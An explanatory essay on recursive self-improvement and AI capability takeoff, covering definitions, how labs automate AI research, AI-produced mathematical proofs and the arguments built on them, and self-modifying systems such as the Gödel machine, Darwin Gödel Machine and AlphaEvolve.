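# Recursive self-improvement and the signals of an AI capability takeoff

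## What are recursive self-improvement and takeoff?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. A takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than their earlier trend. RSI is a mechanism that could produce a takeoff, but AI researchers disagree about whether it would. Many reject the more dramatic versions of the idea, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

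For decades the subject was pure speculation, but part of it is now ordinary practice. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies.

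### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design machines better than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

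Given the definition, it is hard to dispute that the machine could design better ones, but this doesn't establish that an explosion would follow. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left the repetition implicit: the first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on. Even repetition is not enough. Suppose the second machine scores 10 points above the first on some scale, the third 5 points above the second, and the fourth 2.5 above the third, with each later gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none ever scores 20 points above the first.

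Good gave no rate either, so one turn of the loop might take a week or ten years. He also didn't list the inputs, though even a brilliant designer needs chips, electricity, data and time to test designs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the objection precise in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*: an explosion need not follow if new ideas get harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something that AI cannot supply. Good himself had in mind an obstacle to starting the loop. He thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would take a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought.

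Cunningham and colleagues credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" from 2001, and think he probably coined it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Yudkowsky wrote about a "seed AI" and counted a change as recursive only if it raised the system's capacity to improve further. Getting better at chess would not count, because it does not make a program better at improving programs.

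### One name for several things

Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Ord uses the term very inclusively, covering everything from cases where people do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. The AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system, and the gains may explode, settle into a steady speed-up or fizzle out. RSI in this sense goes back at least to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which the company wrote had not yet happened. A headline announcing that RSI "has begun" could therefore be trivially true or sensational, depending on the definition used.

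Ord's sense has the advantage that it builds no forecast into the definition. It does lump together situations that call for quite different evidence.

In the mildest form of recursive self-improvement, AI helps human researchers by writing code and running tests, while people pick the questions and judge the answers. This is already happening, and AI's share of the work is growing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the work in AI research and development (AI R&D) that AI performs. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of R&D work at Anthropic with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

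Running the whole research cycle would be a much bigger step for AI, which would have to generate, test and implement one improvement after another with little human direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this autonomous RSI and cautions against inferring it from research assistance. A rising AI share of research work does not demonstrate a sustained process, and a better component does not necessarily make the whole system better at research. Cunningham and colleagues add that even if AI could do all the work at the same cost, slow adoption or regulation might keep people in the cycle.

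"Explosive" describes the pace of progress, and full automation does not guarantee that pace. Definitions of an intelligence explosion also differ. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for a mathematical extreme in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Ord considers a case in which RSI makes research ten times faster and the speed-up then stays at ten. Society would face a decade of progress every year, which is an explosion by the first definition but not by the second. The first definition is more useful for anyone who has to prepare.

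An intelligence explosion in that sense is a takeoff driven by AI's own research. A takeoff could also have other causes, such as a sudden jump in the supply of chips or a discovery by a human researcher. A software intelligence explosion is a narrower case of an intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms, data and code without more or better chips.

The "self" in the name has also raised questions. The critic Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks precisely what it is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) offers one answer in a footnote, saying that the word is purely structural and "auto-improvement" would do as well. The loop can run through many AI agents, people, automated graders and data centres, and no single program has to rewrite its own code.

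These definitions don't answer Salvaggio's main worry, which is that a sealed improvement loop with no fresh input will degrade into noise, like a microphone in front of its own speaker. Any improvement loop needs a source for the signal that separates better from worse. For some work, such as coding, that signal is easy to get because code either passes its tests or fails them. Nobody has a comparable test for choosing a research question. How serious the worry is therefore depends on which parts of AI research have a good signal and which still rely on human judgement.

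### How labs build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Building one begins with ideas for changing the network's design, the data, or the training method. People have kept more control over this stage than any other. Anthropic tested its Claude models on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another copy of Claude judged whether that step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The test favored the models because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's next step was weak. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

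Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

Labs then try ideas out on small models, because full-size trials cost too much. AI agents can write, run and tune these experiments. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so it does not predict how much faster anyone could train a frontier model. Even with faster agents, what works in a small model may fail in a large one.

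The ideas that survive go into pretraining, the long run in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Researchers track progress using the loss, which measures how well the model compresses the information in text (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). AI can produce some of the training data before the run and fix faults during it. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days. The training computation is still limited by the speed of the chips and can take three months or more.

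Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training. The model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever patterns led to success. In this stage, models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as useful assistants. Much recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from a variant with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. AI contributes directly, since the model produces the attempts it learns from. The method works best on checkable tasks, whose results a program can test easily and reliably, such as a formal proof or code with good tests.

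Evaluation is the last step, and AI does some of the grading. Anthropic, for instance, uses a Claude judge to decide whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. This is fast, but a judge that shares the model's blind spots will miss the same mistakes. Once the new model is good enough for internal use, staff use it for the next round of ideas and code, which completes one cycle of the loop.

### Software loops and hardware loops

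AI can also improve AI through hardware, by designing better chips for existing factories or helping to invent new tools for making chips. These loops are slow because new chips have to be manufactured and then need data centres to run in. Chan and colleagues put the usual delay at years, whereas a lab can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately.

Ord calls the time for one turn of a loop its generation time, and it varies widely. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. A better pretraining method takes months to yield gains. A better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps, can take seconds.

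However, the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Ord gives the example of an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold while the underlying model stays the same. It may improve at first, but he thinks it is very unlikely to get far. Loops that change the model itself are slower. If each cycle includes a new three-month pretraining run, there can be at most four cycles a year, however fast the researchers work. Labs can partly avoid this limit by improving one model repeatedly after pretraining, or by finding methods that need shorter runs, but nobody knows how much further progress either approach will allow.

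### Units for measuring progress

Effective compute puts hardware and software progress on one scale. It is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A year later it trains another with 2 × 10²⁵, using algorithms that need a third as much computation for the same result. Its effective compute has risen sixfold, with a factor of two from hardware and a factor of three from software. Without new chips, it would still have tripled. A software intelligence explosion would have to come entirely from such improvements in algorithms.

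Estimates of the software factor depend on the measure used. Cunningham and colleagues measure the training needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That requirement fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Chan and colleagues use a recent estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows more than sixfold a year. The two factors are also less independent than multiplying them implies. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute, so some apparent software progress depends on having the chips.

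People easily confuse two further measures of AI's effect on the pace of research. The first, labour uplift, is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now produce with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that with a fourfold uplift, the company would be equally happy if it lost all its AI assistance but its technical staff could somehow do four hours of work in every hour. That work includes meetings and thinking as well as writing code, so counting code overstates uplift. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research.

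Capability acceleration is how many times faster measured capabilities are rising than in an earlier period. It is lower than labour uplift would suggest, because research needs computing power for experiments (compute) as well as labour. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour becomes four times as productive and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times. If compute also doubles, progress speeds up about 2.9 times, but AI assistance accounts for only part of that. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

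## Why would an AI that proves hard theorems be expected to improve itself?

AI labs train models by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as formal proofs. Computers can also test much of what AI research produces, such as code that has to run faster or a small model that has to reach a lower loss. If practice against a checker has made AI good at proofs, similar practice might make it good at building AI. This argument seemed much less hypothetical after AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

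### A year of theorems

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that uses problems with known answers. In February 2026, mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, ten research-level questions whose answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. The models solved more than half in the week they were given, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

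AI models began to resolve famous mathematical problems in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. By July, the AI model Fable had helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is a long-standing claim in algebra about when one polynomial map can undo another. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

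In September OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the proof set off a heated dispute over how much credit human mathematicians deserved.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, according to Häggström (2026) in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* Later that month the company's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time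 Refutation*, reported that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler versions within days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the formula misses by about 3,100. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 100,000 when x is ten billion. Mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) says that they had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...".

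As late as August, AI seemed unlikely to solve the problem soon. Anthropic had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try, and Claude failed, though it found a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to being solved than the week before.

OpenAI's October release then included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that limits the error to x raised to some fixed power less than 1, rather than to roughly the square root of x. Human experts worked through this proof, which they had not done for most other AI proofs of the time, and one of them called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

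Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, produced the full proof with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with one of OpenAI's announcements and ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The generalised version extends the original hypothesis to related functions, which describe, for instance, how evenly the primes divide among those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. He made the proof public on 20 November.

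The proof was published as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which each step of an argument is written as code and checked by a small program called a kernel. Mathematicians usually take months to check a major proof, but by that same evening Sutherland (2026) had reported, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that all 175,187 modules compiled and that two independently written kernels had accepted the whole proof.

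The certification came the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of formal mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is the right one, which experts had already vetted.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
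- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and also found no errors.

Understanding the proof took longer. Alpöge said a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, after admitting that an earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 25 November Anthropic replaced the code with a readable edition, also made with Claude. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, counted about 478,000 lines in it, while VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) gives 76,000 for the compact version. Rubinstein's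 guide for human readers was 265 pages long by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

De Toffoli and Duede think this disqualifies the result as a proof, because by their definition a proof has to give people insight. That is a serious position about mathematics, but it barely weakens the argument about self-improvement, because a lab can adopt a training method that works long before anyone can explain why.

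### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The proof builds on an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. To put an upper limit on the number of points that satisfy an equation, Stepanov built an extra polynomial that vanishes several times at each of those points. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at each point, there can be at most 100 points. But counting repeats depends on differentiation, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

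Alpöge says he set himself and Claude on the path of combining two very different ideas from a toy version of the problem, then guided the work to a full-scale setting that resembled it. The ideas led them to try chains of theta lifts, which carry functions with one kind of symmetry over to another kind, with each lift standing in for one repeated zero. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the prime powers up to X. Alpöge expected that line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of others like it. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

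Other people have divided the credit differently. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) stresses the "extensive *human* guidance" and says he believes current AI could not have done it alone. He may be right, but he cites no failed attempt after October by an AI working without a mathematician. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026), a number theorist who blogs under that pen name, first compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right book in an infinite library and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that the comparison gave Alpöge too little agency and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement. Persiflage also could not tell how much of Alpöge's success with AI came from skill and how much from better models and more computing power.

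If the proof needed an outstanding mathematician to choose the direction, the closest equivalent in AI research is an outstanding AI researcher with a very capable assistant. AI companies employ many such researchers, so that combination could speed up their work considerably, but every round of improvement would still involve a person.

### The forecasts it overturned

Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle the hypothesis in 2035, compared with the 2040s in July. Häggström notes that Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof. When asked, Claude itself estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

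Mowshowitz points out that many people on Metaculus rarely update their numbers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. It was still well after 2026. Forecasters may since have overcorrected. In about a week, a betting market on whether P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low, but he called the jump an overreaction.

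### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", responded to the proof within days. He wrote that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem whose proof by AI would warn of dangerously advanced AI soon to follow. With earlier theorems, one could ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. He thought this excuse no longer worked, because the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had named most often.

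Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and he adds that making better AI is something you can test. He does not specify the methods, but the obvious candidate is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up about 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium and around 90% in weapons-grade uranium. Material at 15% is not an immediate threat, but the same centrifuges can enrich it to 90%, and most of the work is already done because they have removed most of the unwanted isotope. Yudkowsky has the same worry about the process behind the proof. A theorem about prime numbers harms nobody, but the process that produced it might also produce an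 AI that is very good at AI research.

The comparison explains his alarm well, but it assumes the point in dispute, that going from proving theorems to inventing better ways of training AI takes only more of the same work. That is true of getting from 15% to 90%, and a physicist can calculate how much more is needed. Nobody can do that calculation for AI, and inventing training methods might be a different kind of work from proving theorems.

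### Others who drew the same conclusion

The mathematician Häggström comes close to Yudkowsky's conclusion. He thinks that within months AI may be good enough at AI research to start a spiral of self-improvement, because mathematical ability has much in common with competence at AI research. He says the same of software engineering and cybersecurity, where AI has also made tremendous advances in the past year. But all three fields are full of tasks that a program can check, so the advances may be a single piece of evidence that training against a checker works very well, rather than three separate warnings.

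Some people responded to the proof by suggesting that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, accepted this and replied that if even that problem was easier than expected, finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might be too. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on a training method, this one depends on human misjudgement. It works only if people overestimated the difficulty of both problems for the same reason. Claude could draw on 167 years of accumulated results in number theory, while research on training large models has a much shorter history.

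Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician whose checks helped confirm the proof, said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". The remark supports Yudkowsky's claim that people had named this warning sign in advance, though it gives no mechanism. Häggström remembered another example in a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, but when he checked, he found that Alexander had written about P versus NP instead.

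An older idea holds that work on mathematics could lead to general AI. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies invest in the field because they see "the key to general intelligence" in combining machine learning with mathematical precision. He was describing companies' motives, and general intelligence differs from AI that improves AI.

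Many people found the proof momentous without seeing it as a sign of self-improvement. Yates thinks AI has overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour, but he writes about what will happen to mathematicians. VentureBeat says the technological singularity has not arrived, because human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

### The argument in four premises

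Yudkowsky's version is only a few sentences long. To get from theorems all the way to an intelligence explosion, it needs four premises:

1. The training that yields proofs works on any checkable task.
2. Enough of AI research is checkable.
3. Better research yields AI that can do still more of the research.
4. The gains from each round outrun the rising difficulty of the next one and the scarcity of inputs such as chips.

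There is good reason to believe that the training is general, because nothing in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is specific to mathematics. If software tests or a stopwatch replace the proof checker, the same procedure rewards correct or fast code. AlphaEvolve, a related system from Google DeepMind, writes programs, scores them and builds new ones from the best. Two mathematicians and two DeepMind researchers tried it on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It beat the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36. Few of the problems were in the team's own specialities, so the method generalizes well, at least within mathematics.

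Marcus doubts that success in mathematics will extend to other fields. Alpöge and Claude had Lean and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that a large community had built over years. Medicine, biology and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which relied on methods that turned out to be useful for little else. If he is right, AI could keep proving hard theorems and remain a mediocre AI researcher. However, his examples differ from AI research, which consists largely of code and measurements.

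Even a fully general training method would need something to train on, so the argument also depends on how much of AI research a program can check. Proofs are close to ideal for automatic checking. One independent checker finished the complete Riemann proof in under 28 minutes. By contrast, the final test of a new pretraining method is a full-size run, which can take months. Researchers must then still decide whether the new model is better in the ways that matter.

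That last difficulty exists in mathematics too. A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to make sure the formal statement means what people think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, human experts had done this beforehand. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof about the VP versus VNP problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. According to the accompanying paper, as reported by VentureBeat, the match between the formal statements and the informal claims "was judged only by AI readers". AI research has the same kind of gap between a benchmark score and what the benchmark's designers wanted to measure.

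The share of a lab's work that must be checkable depends on the size of the speed-up. Suppose 80% of the work is checkable and AI makes that part instantaneous, while people do the remaining 20% at their old pace. Research then goes only five times faster, however capable the AI becomes. For a hundredfold speed-up, AI would have to do 99% of the work instantly.

Even if AI becomes very good at AI research, recursive self-improvement requires each improved AI to be better at that research than the one before it. Labs improve models in many ways that don't have this effect, such as making them cheaper to run or better at producing images. By Yudkowsky's "seed AI" standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not recursive improvement, since knowing more about prime numbers does not make Claude a better AI researcher. Any gain in its research ability would have to come from the skills used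 to find the proof.

Even when AI improves AI, progress can slow down. Suppose each new AI works twice as fast as the last, but each improvement takes three times as much work to find as the one before. If the first round takes four months, the second takes six and the third nine. If each improvement instead takes only one and a half times as much work, the rounds last four months, three months and two and a quarter, and keep getting shorter, so progress accelerates. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress in either case.

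An intelligence explosion by this route needs all four premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it held, would put the chance of an explosion by this route at about 41%. If only the last premise fails, AI research still gets a considerable boost, which then levels off. Even if the argument fails, an intelligence explosion could still happen, because AI could learn to do AI research in some way that doesn't depend on proving theorems.

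### Theorems that speed up training directly

The theorems could also improve AI directly, because a mathematical discovery might reduce the enormous amount of computation needed to train a large model. Suppose AI found an algorithm that halved the computation needed to train a given model. The lab could then train a better model on the same chips, and the better model could look for the next algorithm. This argument doesn't depend on mathematical skill carrying over to AI research, because the mathematical work would itself be AI research. The better models would still have to make further discoveries, and make them fast enough to keep the loop going.

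Some AI-assisted mathematics already deals with methods close to those used to train AI. Labs train neural networks with variants of gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov proposed a faster version that takes bigger steps when the previous steps were big. Nobody could prove that it always settles at the lowest point instead of swinging back and forth around it. Ernest Ryu, a UCLA mathematician whom OpenAI has since hired, worked on the problem with ChatGPT in October 2025. The model kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful pieces, and Ryu fed the correct ones back to it. He had a proof of a simplified case after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

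Ryu's theorem shows that an existing method works but doesn't provide a faster one. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does even less to save computation, since mathematicians had already relied on the hypothesis for generations. To speed up training directly, a result has to supply a new procedure. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis supplies one, but for 3-SAT, which labs don't solve when they train a neural network.

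## Do new theorems make AI training faster?

In the purest form of this direct route from mathematics to better AI, a program improves itself by proving theorems about its own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which can be quite bad, and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the machine's own starting code and whatever its designers know about the environment. The axioms also include a utility function, which puts a number on future success and counts the cost of computation. The machine then improves itself in three steps:

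1. The proof searcher tries out programs that write proofs and propose new code.
2. It continues until it has proved one particular theorem, that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than leaving the old code in place.
3. The machine runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Keeping the old code would mean continuing to search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is the best one available, given the axioms, the utility function and the initial search strategy.

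Useful proofs of this kind are hard to get, partly because any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as Gödel showed. The machine therefore has to pass up every improvement whose value it cannot prove. People often adopt improvements without proof by trying them out, which weakens Schmidhuber's reply that people could not do much in such a case either.

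The search could also take impractically long. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets a share of 10⁻³⁰, so finding it could take around 10³⁰ times as long as running it. The machine might eventually prove that a faster searcher would be better, but it would have to find that proof with the original, slow searcher.

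Some proofs would be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine only has to show that the rewrite saves more time than it takes to make, without calculating its expected utility.

AI systems are now far better at finding proofs than a search through all possible programs, so the time needed is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2003. Stating the theorem is still a problem. Experts had already agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has axioms that could prove a new training method will produce a better AI researcher, because that depends on how billions of learned numbers will behave on tasks nobody has written down yet.

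### Replacing proof with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proven beneficial. For instance, a tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one setup but confuse it in another.

Their system tries each change on a coding benchmark instead. It begins with one coding agent, a language model with some Python code that gives it tools. Each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to produce a child. The system keeps any child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak agent can have strong descendants. On one benchmark, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored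 below their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark gain is the fairer measure, because choosing the best agent on 50 tasks favours agents that got lucky on those tasks.

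Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which only the original agent made changes, and the gains in that version tapered off quickly. This is small-scale evidence that agents that got better at coding also got better at improving coding agents.

However, the language model never changed during the roughly two-week run, and neither did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The improvements were in the scaffold, such as finer editing tools and a routine that attempts a task several times and picks the best result. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose from 19% with the original scaffold to 59.5% with the evolved one.

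Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes successors, including one called Hyperagents, that can also edit their own procedure for modifying themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure is closer to what a self-improving system needs, since an agent can be good at coding without being good at producing better agents.

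### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also relies on tests, but it can work on the code that trains the model. A person marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and writes an evaluation function that gives any version of the program one or more scores. Gemini models then read earlier versions and their scores, and propose edits. AlphaEvolve runs the edited programs and stores them in a database, which supplies examples for the next proposals.

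AlphaEvolve can save computation by trying candidates on easy tests first and dropping the weak ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that a search needs only thousands of proposals, which makes it practical to spend about 100 compute-hours testing each one. They exclude tasks that require a person to carry out the experiments by hand.

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. It did so by rewriting a program that searches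 for such methods, scoring the program by how few multiplications its methods needed.

The 48-step method uses complex multiplications, each of which takes at least three ordinary ones, so using it directly on the real numbers in a neural network would take more computation than Strassen's 49-step method. The speedup in Gemini's training came instead from AlphaEvolve's improvement to a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the tiles. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve had no description of the hardware and worked only from measured running times.

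Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Training time fell by much less because the kernel accounts for only part of the run. If a kernel takes up a fraction *f* of the training time and becomes *s* times faster, the new training time is 1 − *f* + *f*/*s* of the old one. The two published figures imply that *f* was about 5%, so even an instantaneous kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%. In a 100-day run, the kernel would have taken 5.3 days before the change and 4.3 days after it.

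A 1% saving is worthwhile on a very expensive training run, but it is small next to the usual pace of progress. Chan and colleagues use a rate at which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which is a gain of 1% about every two days. Doubling efficiency once would take 69 such savings, compounded.

The blog post *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* calls an earlier post, which had asked whether AlphaEvolve was the beginning of recursive self-improvement, "a bit over-bullish in hindsight, so far", but it also suggests that dismissing the 1% saving might be like dismissing the first few hundred Covid infections. An epidemic grows when each infection causes more than one other. For AlphaEvolve to start something similar, the 1% saving would have to help produce further savings that were larger or came sooner. Tuning the same kernel again could not do that for long, since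 less than 5% of the training time was left to save there.

AlphaEvolve may help more by saving researchers' time. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. In the same announcement, the company reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% in a kernel for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate different parts of a text. It also describes a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

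### Later results from 2025 and 2026

Engineers at other companies have since automated similar work. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that made production workloads 1.5 to 2 times faster and cut development time from weeks to hours. Agents in *CAKE* (2026) tuned a kernel for small matrix multiplications on Nvidia's B200 chips, making it 1.33 times faster on average over four matrix shapes. On one of those shapes, the new code was slower at first and only 2% faster after further work. These speed-ups apply to particular operations or workloads, so their effect on a whole training run again depends on how much of the run they cover.

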